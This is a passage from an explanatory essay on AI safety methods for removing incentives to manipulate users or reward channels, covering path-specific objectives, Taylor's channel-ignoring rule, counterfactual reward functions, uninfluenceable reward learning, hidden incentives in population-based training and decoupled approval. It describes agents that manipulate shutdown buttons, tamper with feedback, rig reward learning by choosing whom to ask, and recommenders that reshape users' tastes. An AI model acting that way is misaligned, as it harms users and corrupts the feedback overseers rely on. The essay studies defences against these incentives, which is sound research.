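Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* applied a similar idea to AI objectives. Taylor credits the idea to Chris Olah and says she helped formalize it. The system takes an action A, which affects an outcome C both directly and through a channel B. For example, C could be the amount of reward the system receives, and B the source code of the program that computes it. Taylor wants the system to maximize a utility U(C) while ignoring A's effect on C through B.

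Her formula uses two distributions over actions, d and d':

$$v_d(d') = E\big[U(C)\big], \quad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'),\,do(B))$$

The action A determines the channel, while a separately drawn action A' determines everything else about the outcome. A distribution d over actions is optimal if, when d determines the channel, no other distribution d' scores higher than d. The system thus takes the channel's behaviour as given, although its own distribution of actions produces that behaviour.

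In Taylor's first example, an agent with a shutdown button has four possible actions: shut down immediately; press the button and shut down; make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button; or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips. If someone presses it, shutting down immediately is worth 10, pressing the button oneself is worth 5, and making paperclips is worth 0.

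Let p be the probability that the button gets pressed. If the agent treats p as fixed, shutting down immediately is worth 10p, pressing the button 5p, making 10 paperclips 10(1 − p), and destroying the button 9(1 − p). Pressing or destroying the button is never best, as Taylor wanted. But if the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips looks better. If it always makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and shutting down looks better. The only consistent solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half, so that p = 0.5.

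By Taylor's formula this policy is worth 5, but its real utility is always 0. There are no paperclips when the agent shuts down and nobody presses the button, and when it makes paperclips, people press the button and the paperclips no longer count toward utility. An agent that ignores a channel won't manipulate it, but can choose badly because the channel still operates.

Another drawback, described in a comment under Taylor's post, is that the agent ignores signs of a change it did nothing to cause. Suppose a coin flip determines whether people will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before choosing what to make. It should make paperclips if the button will be pressed and staples if not. Under Taylor's rule, however, the coin carries no information about the separately imagined button, so the agent makes whichever product scores higher on average.

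### Which parts of the world to leave alone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the approach to tasks with many steps and describe the kind of state whose paths a designer should remove. They split the state of the world at each step into a delicate part, z, and a robust part, s. A state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily have bad results.

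They give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- Not ordered: there may be no sound ethical ranking of its possible values, or writing one into a system may itself be unethical. A user's political views are an example.
- Vague: a ranking may exist, but we may not trust the designers to describe it.
- Unenforceable: the designers can write down a suitable reward, but the system can stop it from applying. If z is the physical implementation of the reward function, an altered z might no longer punish the alteration.
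- Illegal: the law may forbid pursuing the reward. Deliberately moving the market price of an asset, for instance, may be market manipulation.
- Structural: the designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge may have to apply the law without regard to its political consequences.

Leaving z out of the reward isn't enough to solve the problem. In the last section's subscription example, the reward counted only renewals, but the system still gained from creating a craving because the craving made renewal more likely. Whenever the delicate state affects the robust state, the system can have a reason to influence the delicate state in order to change the robust one.

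Removing that reason makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots, but which you can fumble with, or even use as a mallet, without opening. They also compare it to a website that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files, a step that prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

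They hypothesize that political beliefs are relatively stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. They also relate the problem of stability to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), because a system with no incentive to influence a delicate state might still do so systematically if that state is statistically linked to its score.

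### The definition and its proof

In the general diagram, the action at each step affects the next robust state and the next delicate state. Each state also affects the other at the following step, and both can affect the reward. The designer removes every arrow from an action or a robust state into a later delicate state, starting from the step when the system decides. The arrows out of the delicate state remain.

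Definition 5.1 of *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* needs three things: the diagram G' that is left after this removal, a policy π for the system's later actions, and a default action ā. The path-specific objective for an action a is its path-specific effect on the total return $\mathcal{U}$, along the arrows of G' and relative to ā. Proposition 1 gives this effect a simple form. With the constant term written out, it is

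$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a} \;-\; \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}$$

The first term is the return if the system takes action a but the delicate state evolves as it would have under ā. The second term is the ordinary return from the default action. It is the same whichever action the system considers, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest.

The proof begins with the graphical test. In G', no directed path runs from the action to any later delicate state, so none runs from the action through a delicate state to the reward. By the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, G' admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The theorem covers only a single decision, so the definition fixes the later actions with π.

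Under Pearl's definition, any equation that has lost an input then uses the value that input would have had under the default action. The removal cuts every route from the action to the delicate state, so the delicate state takes its default values, $Z_{\bar a}$, throughout the calculation. The path-specific effect is the total effect of $a$ in this modified model, which is the difference above.

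An action that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is therefore optimal for the ordinary return in the modified one. So to find out what the system has reason to influence, we should look at G', which has no preference path. The system's actions may still alter the delicate state as a side effect.

For the reading assistant, suppose taste is the delicate state, knowledge is part of the robust state, and Light reading is the default. The Lesson then scores +1 relative to the default, Light reading scores 0, and the Hook scores −2, so the assistant chooses the Lesson.

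The substitution applies wherever preferences enter the calculation, including where they drive the user's behaviour. Let $S_t(a,\theta)$ be the state at step t if the system does a and the user acts on preferences θ. Write $\Theta_a$ for the preferences that a would really produce, $\Theta_{\bar a}$ for those the default would produce and $\Theta_k$ for today's. The reward counted for step t is then

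$$R\big(S_t(a,\Theta_a);\,\Theta_k\big) \quad\text{or}\quad R\big(S_t(a,\Theta_{\bar a});\,\Theta_{\bar a}\big)$$

The left-hand expression is current-reward-function optimization, in which the user's actual, changed preferences still determine their behavior. The right-hand expression is the path-specific objective, which does not include those changed preferences. In the subscription example, creating the craving raises the left-hand score but not the right-hand one.

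The same construction works when the delicate state is another agent's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses it in a war game where one player's move can deceive the other. Its algorithm removes the arrow from the first player's decision to the second's, draws the second player's behaviour from a fixed distribution, and trains the first player in the altered game. The first player is then rewarded only for the direct effect of its move, so it learns the honest policy. This works only if some reward remains outside the removed path, because otherwise all moves would score the same.

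A diagram can also make an unsafe procedure look safe. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this objection to the recommender that Everitt and colleagues reward for predicted clicks. If developers fit the prediction model to past users' data, the model depends on how people react to recommended content. The trained recommender then adapts to how people can be influenced, although the usual diagram shows no path through their changed opinions.

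*Discovering Agents* shows the dependence by adding a node for the rule that governs each variable. It concludes that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no rule except the system's own policy depends on another. It lists the work of Farquhar and colleagues among the applications that this condition puts in doubt, but also cites them for a fuller description of the procedure that Everitt and colleagues probably intended.

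### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route is too slow and earns only a small reward. The short route would earn a large reward, but a person is standing on it, beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
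| Take the long way | Reward 1; task ends | Reward 1; task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10; task ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way, for a return of 0 + 10 = 10. The example shows what is wrong with this by including a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, which makes the return −1. The designers could use the corrected reward in a case this simple, but the path-specific objective is meant for cases where they can't write one.

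Suppose the path-specific agent fixes the person's position at "on the path" when it evaluates a plan. Barging and then taking the short way earns nothing, because in the calculation the person is still in the way. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

A third agent follows the same objective but has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges into the person by accident. When that happens, it deliberately takes the short way at the next step.

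| Agent | What it does | Return on the given reward | Path-specific return | Return on the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | n/a | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random moves | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random moves | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The figures for the fallible agent follow if a random move is equally likely to be either of the two actions that have an effect. It then barges by accident 5% of the time. After an accident it takes the short way 95% of the time and the long way otherwise, so its expected return is

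$$0.95\times 1 + 0.05\times(0.95\times 10 + 0.05\times 1) \approx 1.43$$

The corrected reward subtracts 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, which leaves about 0.88, or 0.9 when rounded.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that we often want an agent to respond to changed circumstances without having tried to bring them about, though it may seem wrong for the agent to profit from an accident it caused. Taking the long way wouldn't put the person back on the path. If the agent did so anyway, it would earn 1 on the given reward but only 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 on the corrected one.

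This reply depends on when the agent fixes the person's position. If it kept using the position from the start of the task, the short way would still look blocked after the accident, and the agent would take the long way. To adapt, it must use the person's current position each time it decides.

The reply is less convincing when the delicate state is someone's taste. Suppose a reading assistant accidentally gives a user a craving for sensational stories. If it starts each decision from the user's current taste, it will serve the craving from the next day on. It has no reason to help the user lose the craving, just as the agent in the example has no reason to pull the person out of the river. An assistant that kept using the original taste wouldn't exploit the craving, but it would also ignore the new interest of a user who had decided to take up cooking. The objective doesn't distinguish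 the two changes, so a designer who wants the assistant to respect the interest in cooking would need another way to detect the accidental craving.

### Keeping, penalizing and ignoring

A system that has no reason to change a user's preferences differs from one that tries to keep them constant and from one that is penalized for changing them. Farquhar and colleagues draw this contrast with several earlier methods, including a 2021 proposal to penalize recommenders for the preference shifts they cause. The difference is clearest when preferences are already changing for other reasons.

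Suppose a user is losing interest in cycling and would take up cooking without any prompting. A system that aims to keep preferences constant would try to prevent this change, perhaps by hiding recipes. A large enough penalty for any departure from the user's current taste would have the same result. By the graphical test, such a penalty even creates an instrumental control incentive, because it adds a path from the action through the user's taste to the penalty. A designer can instead penalize departures from the taste the user would have had under a default policy. Hiding the recipes would then be penalized, but the system would still have an incentive to control the user's taste because taste would still affect the score.

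A path-specific objective with that same default would use the cooking taste in its calculation. Hiding recipes wouldn't change the taste it uses, so the system would gain nothing from interfering.

The size of the gain also determines how large a penalty on changing the user's taste must be. The Hook earns 10 and the Lesson 5, so the penalty must exceed 5 to make the assistant prefer the Lesson. If the changed user rated day 2 at 100, the penalty would have to exceed 95. The path-specific score of the Hook is 2 in both cases, because it doesn't use the changed user's rating. A penalty also requires the designer to measure how bad each change is, which comes close to writing a reward for the delicate state.

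Penalties have an advantage when harm comes from carelessness. Suppose the fallible ice-cream agent could rule out the accident by walking more carefully, with a deduction of 0.05 from its reward. Its corrected return would rise from about 0.88 to 0.95, so an agent that optimized the corrected reward would walk more carefully. The path-specific agent would not, because its own score would fall from 1 to 0.95. It counts the person's fall as neither a benefit nor a harm. In a simulated recommender, the path-specific objective likewise slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it.

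### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues claim that several existing safety methods are versions of a path-specific objective, and that these methods differ mainly in what they treat as delicate and what they replace it with.

| Proposal | State to protect | What the score uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | The reward function | Today's reward function |
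| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A fixed model of the original preferences |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | The one that would have resulted from a default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that generates the reward | Its output for a different action, sampled from the same policy |
| Context swapping | No explicit division of the state | Situations from a fixed pool of parallel environments |
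| Taylor's rule | The ignored channel | The channel as a separately drawn action would leave it |

Current-reward-function optimization matches a path-specific objective only if the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, and a human user's preferences do have such an effect.

Context swapping, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed in 2020, moves a population of systems to new environments at each step so that a system doesn't benefit from its own changes to users. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each system returns to the same environment after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it. The parallel environments also become less alike over time, whereas a path-specific objective recalculates its substitute from the current situation at each decision.

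Taylor's rule mostly covers one-step decisions and draws the channel separately from what the agent has observed. The path-specific definition calculates the delicate state under the default action, using the same chance events as in the real world. In the coin example, the coin would therefore still show whether people will press the button, and the agent could respond to it without trying to influence them.

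If the claimed unification is right, all these methods require stability, a requirement that Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged. Freezing a reward function or asking for approval of a different action removes an incentive to cause harm, but the designer still has to show that the system won't cause it by accident.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case of the framework in which the delicate state takes the values that the system's own actions would produce, which restores the incentive to influence the user's preferences. To remove that incentive, the substituted values must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. Both today's preferences and forecasts of how they would develop under a default policy meet this condition, but the two can favour different actions when a user's preferences would have changed anyway.

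## Which preferences to put in place of the real ones

The designer of a path-specific objective has to choose the substitute preferences, called the baseline, to use in the calculation. The obvious candidates are the user's current preferences, their preferences when they first used the system, a forecast of how their preferences will change naturally, and the preferences they would have under some default policy. The choice can matter a lot, as the reading assistant example shows.

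Suppose its user may change without the assistant's help. If left alone, the user will have a new taste by day 2 with probability 1/2. The new taste rates day 2 at 1 after the Lesson, at 4 after Light reading and at 1 after the Hook. Write p for the probability of the new taste in whatever baseline the designer picks. The scores over both days are then

$$\text{Lesson: } 5-3p \qquad \text{Light: } 4+2p \qquad \text{Hook: } 2-p$$

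The table gives the results for three baselines. For the last one, the default policy sends everyone the same fixed reading list, which we suppose lowers the chance of a change in tastes to 1/10.

| Baseline | p | Lesson | Light | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's taste | 0 | **5** | 4 | 2 |
| Forecast of natural change | 1/2 | 3.5 | **5** | 1.5 |
| Taste under the fixed reading list | 1/10 | **4.7** | 4.2 | 1.9 |

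The Hook scores lower than Light reading for every value of p, so the designer doesn't need an accurate forecast to stop the assistant from choosing it. But the choice between the Lesson and Light reading flips at p = 1/5. The assistant chooses the Lesson if the designer puts the chance of a change at 10%, and Light reading if the designer puts it at 30%.

### Today's preferences or the first ones

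*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* does not settle whether a fixed baseline should use the user's initial preferences or their current ones. Its table of baselines uses $z_t$, the delicate state at the time of the decision, but its text suggests the initial state, and its recommender experiment uses the users' initial preferences. The two are the same at the first decision of a task, the one shown in the paper's main diagram, but over months of use the choice between them can lead to very different behaviour.

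Suppose the system re-anchors, meaning that it resets the baseline to the user's current preferences at every step. The user's taste for sensational stories starts with a weight of 0.20, and each step raises it by 0.01 as a side effect. After 30 steps the weight is 0.50, but no single comparison shows this increase because each covers only one step's change of 0.01.

The system gains nothing from the drift at the time it causes it, but it later acts on the changed preferences. If a sensational story earns ten times the weight and an ordinary article earns 4, the article is better at first because the story earns only 2. After 21 steps the weight is 0.41, the story earns 4.1, and the system switches to sensational stories to suit a taste that its own choices produced. A designer could record the starting weight and periodically compare the current weight with it. That would reveal the total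 change of 0.30, but not how much of it the system had caused.

If the system keeps using the initial preferences, the weight in its calculations stays at 0.20 and the switch never happens. But after a few years it may be serving preferences the person no longer has. Carroll and colleagues call this problem reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers first learn a model of what a user, Charlie, likes, then train the chatbot to score well on that model over long conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. In their conspiracy example, an objective based on initial preferences doesn't lead the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if he starts with his ordinary preferences, but if he is already one, the system shows him conspiracy content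 forever.

Initial preferences can reward influence if the system uses them only to rate outcomes. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would be averse to the life, yet by his initial preferences the assistant should push him into it. A path-specific objective would also hold his motivation fixed when predicting what he does, so the assistant would score no higher for motivating him. This protects him from ending up in that life, but it also leaves him without help towards what he most wants.

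Sometimes the user has an opinion about which baseline the system should use. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. With her first request, she in effect asked the assistant to use her initial preferences as the baseline, but treating that request as binding would override what she wants now.

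### Forecasting change the system did not cause

A forecast lets the baseline change over time, but only in ways the system's current choice can't affect. Farquhar and colleagues describe two versions. For a policy baseline, the designer picks a trustworthy default policy and simulates how the user's preferences would develop under it. For a state baseline, the designer writes down a rule for how preferences tend to change from one step to the next, without modelling any policy. They consider the policy baseline the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The state baseline requires only knowledge of how preferences usually change, and a fixed baseline works if preferences change little. They add that the substitute values must not depend on the policy the system is currently learning, because the standard proofs that training converges would no longer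 apply.

As defined, both versions start from the user's present state at each decision, so they re-anchor too. If side effects have already raised the weight on sensational stories to 0.30, the forecast starts from 0.30. A designer could instead run the forecast from the user's first day, but it would then leave out everything else that has happened to the user since, such as a new job or an illness.

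Preferences are hard to forecast because nobody observes them directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning a forecast from records of past use. They assume a known rule for how a user with given preferences picks an item from a list. A neural network takes in the lists a user has seen and the choices they made, and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Training adjusts the network until the predicted preferences, combined with the choice rule, predict the item the user picked.

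To forecast how a different recommender would affect the user, the method takes a list that this recommender would show, uses the model to simulate the user's choice, adds both to the user's history and repeats. With simulated users, the forecasts were almost as good as those made with full knowledge of how preferences changed. With real users, the choice rule might be wrong, and a new recommender could create histories unlike any in the records. The authors hope that data collected under many different recommenders will help with the second problem.

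They call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline, since people's preferences change anyway. To approximate how preferences would change without a recommender, they use the preferences a user would develop with one that picks items at random. The approximation is imperfect because random items also influence people.

A forecast also describes what will happen, whether or not it is good for the user. If Alice would drift back to fast food when left alone, an assistant that uses the natural forecast will plan for a user who wants fast food, which is what she asked it to prevent. With a default policy, the designer can choose one that supports Alice's original request, but the designer is then deciding which of her possible future preferences the assistant should serve.

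### Counterfactual reward functions

Everitt and colleagues use a policy baseline for reward functions. A counterfactual reward function is the one that would have been in force at each step if a fixed safe policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, had chosen all the system's actions. They draw this as a twin network, a causal diagram with two copies of most variables. One copy holds what actually happens and the other holds what would have happened under the safe policy. The two copies share whatever the system's actions can't affect, such as what the users intended in the first place. The system then maximizes

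$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the actual state at step t and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function from the other copy.

To evaluate a plan, the system first predicts the states and reward-function updates the plan would lead to. It infers what the users intend from these predictions and its past data. It then works out which updates they would have made under the safe policy, and scores the predicted states by the resulting reward functions. In the rocks and diamonds gridworld, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can tell that the user would then have corrected it, so it collects diamonds.

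This agent can plan ahead for updates to its objective, unlike the agent that ignores them. If it is unsure whether the users would have come to reward rocks or diamonds, it can choose actions that do reasonably well either way. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may make it more careful about side effects.

Their Claim 5 is that if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, in the senses defined earlier, the only instrumental goal the system may still have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The proof again uses the diagram, in which every path from the actual reward function to the score passes through the system's later actions. The actual reward function can therefore affect the score only as evidence that helps the system choose those actions.

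The method depends on the system's ability to work out what would have happened. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to do so if the same stable causal mechanisms govern the actual and counterfactual worlds, though this may require a lot of computation. A second weakness is that the system may ignore a real update that the users wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Suppose a user takes up cooking after the assistant shows them a cooking essay. If the safe policy would never have shown the essay, the counterfactual user still prefers cycling, and the assistant keeps serving cycling articles to someone who now wants recipes. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest building the system so that it ignores future changes to the learning process. The users could then replace the process with one that outputs the current reward function, and the system would have no incentive to stop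 them.

When the reward function represents a person's preferences, the formula uses the counterfactual user's ratings but the real user's states. Like current-reward-function optimization, it would therefore still reward creating a craving in the earlier subscription example, unless the designer also uses the counterfactual preferences to predict behaviour.

### When a system can steer what it learns

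*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general condition for agents that learn their reward function while acting on it, and explains it using the example of a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't affect what it will find. If it is told to maximize the one that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximize the one that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, it can still write its own message, but that message gives it no information about which reward function that is.

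They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience merely provides evidence about those facts. In symbols, with h for the complete history of actions and observations, R for a reward function and μ for a possible environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they don't appear in $P(R \mid \mu)$.

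Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, which is worth 10, than as a doctor, which is worth 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process riggable, because the agent's policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with.

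A process can be unriggable and still be open to manipulation. In one chess example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that switches the reward to the other colour without changing which colour it plays. The chance that the reward is for white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

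Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by defining the right reward function as the one the process would have produced under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual agent, which uses this definition, in a small gridworld based on the career example. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent asks a parent by walking to them. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right reward function is the one her answer would indicate.

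| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Its own estimate | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

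In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only a spoken answer sets its reward function. The second case is more worrying for a system that serves people. Until the agent asks someone, it gives the banker's reward half weight, so it avoids a question whose answer would make its task less rewarding. An assistant like this would have a reason not to ask what its user wants whenever it expected an inconvenient reply.

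The counterfactual agent has no such reason, but it still has an incentive to gather information. In the last case, it could take the money at once for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Walking to the mother and acting on her answer is worth 5.0, so it makes the extra moves to ask her. Asking is harmless in a gridworld and often desirable elsewhere, since a system should find out what people want. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a system could also learn about its users' preferences by forcefully interrogating them. Uninfluenceable learning removes the incentive to change users' answers, but it does not prevent the system from getting those answers by undesirable means.

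Direct learning, another uninfluenceable design, treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and everything the users do as evidence about it. It needs no default policy, but the designer has to specify how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The system can't learn this relation from its data, since it never observes the intended reward function. If the designer gets the relation wrong, the system may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

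Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. This is a serious limitation, because an uninfluenceable process can't target what a user will actually want after two years with the system, which depends on the system. It has to target something the system can't influence, such as what the user would want after two years under a default policy.

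### A hidden incentive in a simulated recommender

Designers can apply a baseline only where they know an incentive enters training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an incentive can enter through a procedure meant only to tune a system. The paper studies cases where a learner's behaviour changes the data it will see later, as when a recommender changes its users. An incentive is present if such a change would improve performance, and it is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. The incentive to change users is normally hidden in a myopic recommender, because training does not reward it for later effects.

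The procedure they tested, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel. Every few steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. This selection forms an outer loop around the ordinary training. Suppose a learner happens to change its users so that they become easier to predict. Its own training never rewards the change, but its later results improve, so the outer loop copies that learner.

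Their simplest test in reinforcement learning is a game that an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The agents trained only on immediate reward, so they should have defected. Without an outer loop, they almost always did. With population-based training and a large population, they often learned to cooperate.

This happened even when selection followed every step, so the longer time-scale of the outer loop can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation between successive actions, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and is now receiving the benefit. In support, they show that Q-learning without any outer loop came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point they had set up to make this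 possible. Setting the horizon to one step is therefore not always enough to make a system short-sighted.

Their remedy is context swapping, described earlier, which rotates learners through parallel environments so that the next learner gets the benefit of cooperating. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except with small populations and frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

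They then built a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user type, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. If x is the user type and y the top article's type, the user's loyalty g and interest W change as follows:

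$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,y} \qquad\qquad W_{x,y} \leftarrow W_{x,y} + 0.003$$

The simulation then rescales the user's interests to keep their overall size the same. A recommender can therefore predict clicks better by learning about its users, by attracting types of users who are easy to predict, or by narrowing its users' interests.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. When the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, population-based training still caused more change above 60% accuracy, so better predictions alone don't explain the effect. Below 60%, it caused less change than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely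 crude representation of reality, and they built the influence on users into it. The experiment is evidence that an outer loop can increase such influence, but it doesn't measure the size of that influence in real recommenders.

Context swapping did not work here, probably because the parallel environments drift apart and come to need different recommendations.

### Three baselines in the same simulation

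Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in this simulation. They kept the ten user types and ten article types, ran 20 environments for 2,000 steps with selection every ten steps, and repeated everything with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as the delicate state and loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender may try to win loyal users by serving them well but should not try to change what they like.

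They applied the baselines to the score that decides which recommenders the outer loop copies. Instead of rating a recommender by how well it does with the interests users really have by then, they rated it by one of three substitutes:

- Fixed: the users' interests at the start of the run.
- Policy: the interests users would have developed if a recommender had picked articles at random.
- State: interests calculated from a simple rule, by which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

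All three reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, and loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time, partly because the designers of a simulation know every user's interests and the rule by which they change.

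The choice of baseline may still matter despite the similar results, because interests in this simulation change only in response to what recommenders show. Nobody takes up cooking because of a friend, for example, and tastes would stay the same if the recommenders stopped. The test therefore leaves out the kind of change that made the reading assistant prefer the Lesson under one baseline and Light reading under another.

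Context swapping did worse than any of the three. It slowed learning at first, which kept the drift low, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift. Krueger and colleagues had found no significant effect on drift when they combined context swapping with population-based training. Neither result supports using it for recommenders.

Some drift remained under every baseline, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and their interests change fastest when they see the same topic repeatedly. An accurate recommender often shows users their favourite topics, so it narrows their interests even when its objective doesn't reward this.

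## Learning from approval of an action that was not performed

Each of these baselines requires a record of the user's earlier preferences, a forecast of later ones or a simulation of a default policy, but decoupled approval requires none of these. The system performs one action and asks the user to rate another, which it draws separately from the same policy. Training uses the rating to make the rated action more or less likely. If the performed action sways the user, the rating changes, but the performed action gets no credit for the change.

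*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) motivates the method with an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to get better answers. The assistant is meant to follow the user's current preferences and gain nothing from changing them. In the paper, tampering means any interference with the process that produces the feedback, including interference with a person.

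### Feedback that the system can corrupt

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward reaches the learning algorithm intact. A corrupt-feedback Markov decision process drops this assumption. At each step, the system performs an action a in state s, which leads to a new state s′, and it also sends the user a query k. The user's true answer is δ(s, k), but the algorithm receives

$$\tilde d = c\big(s',\,k,\,\delta(s,k)\big)$$

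The function c is the corruption. It depends on s′, and therefore on what the system has just done.

No algorithm can learn under every possible c. If c replaces every answer with the same number, for instance, the answers carry no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is additive and query-independent, which means that it adds an offset to the true answer:

$$c(s',k,d) = d + c_{s'}$$

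The offset can be large, and the system's action can change it, but at any one step it doesn't depend on what the query is about. For example, an agent might be able to press a button that adds points to its feedback score.

Each query is about an action, and the answer is the user's approval, a number for how much the user wants the system to take that action in that state. Unlike a reward, which rates a single step, approval is supposed to reflect everything the action leads to. The reading assistant's user would have to approve of the Lesson more than of Light reading because of the better article it makes possible. Since approval already includes later consequences, the algorithm can maximize it one step at a time. This means using a discount factor of zero, where the discount factor is the number by which training multiplies rewards for each further step into the future. The approver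 has to look ahead instead, and the theory assumes they do so well enough that the most approved action at each step is also the one with the highest long-run return.

A discount factor of zero removes the incentive to set up an opportunity for tampering later on. But an action can still corrupt the rating of that same action. David Lindner, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025), concedes the same about MONA, which also trains short-sightedly on far-sighted approval. An ordinary algorithm asks about the action it performs, so k = a, and it ends up maximizing

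$$\delta(s,a) + E\big[c_{s'} \mid s,a\big]$$

An action that the user dislikes will win if it brings a large enough offset.

The system could instead describe each action to a supervisor and wait for a score before performing it. No action could then corrupt its own score. Uesato and colleagues consider this approach impractical because a person would have to respond at every step. Decoupling offers similar protection and lets the supervisor answer later. Decoupling builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which learn from approval of an action that may differ from the one they take. In a post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues also relate it to Counterfactual Oracles, question-answering systems that never train on feedback about an answer a supervisor has seen.

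### Where the corruption cancels

The simpler version of the algorithm is a policy gradient method, which adjusts the parameters θ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ to make well-rated actions more likely. Each step goes as follows:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$.
3. Perform a, which leads to s′, and receive the possibly corrupted approval $\tilde d$ of k.
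4. Update the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

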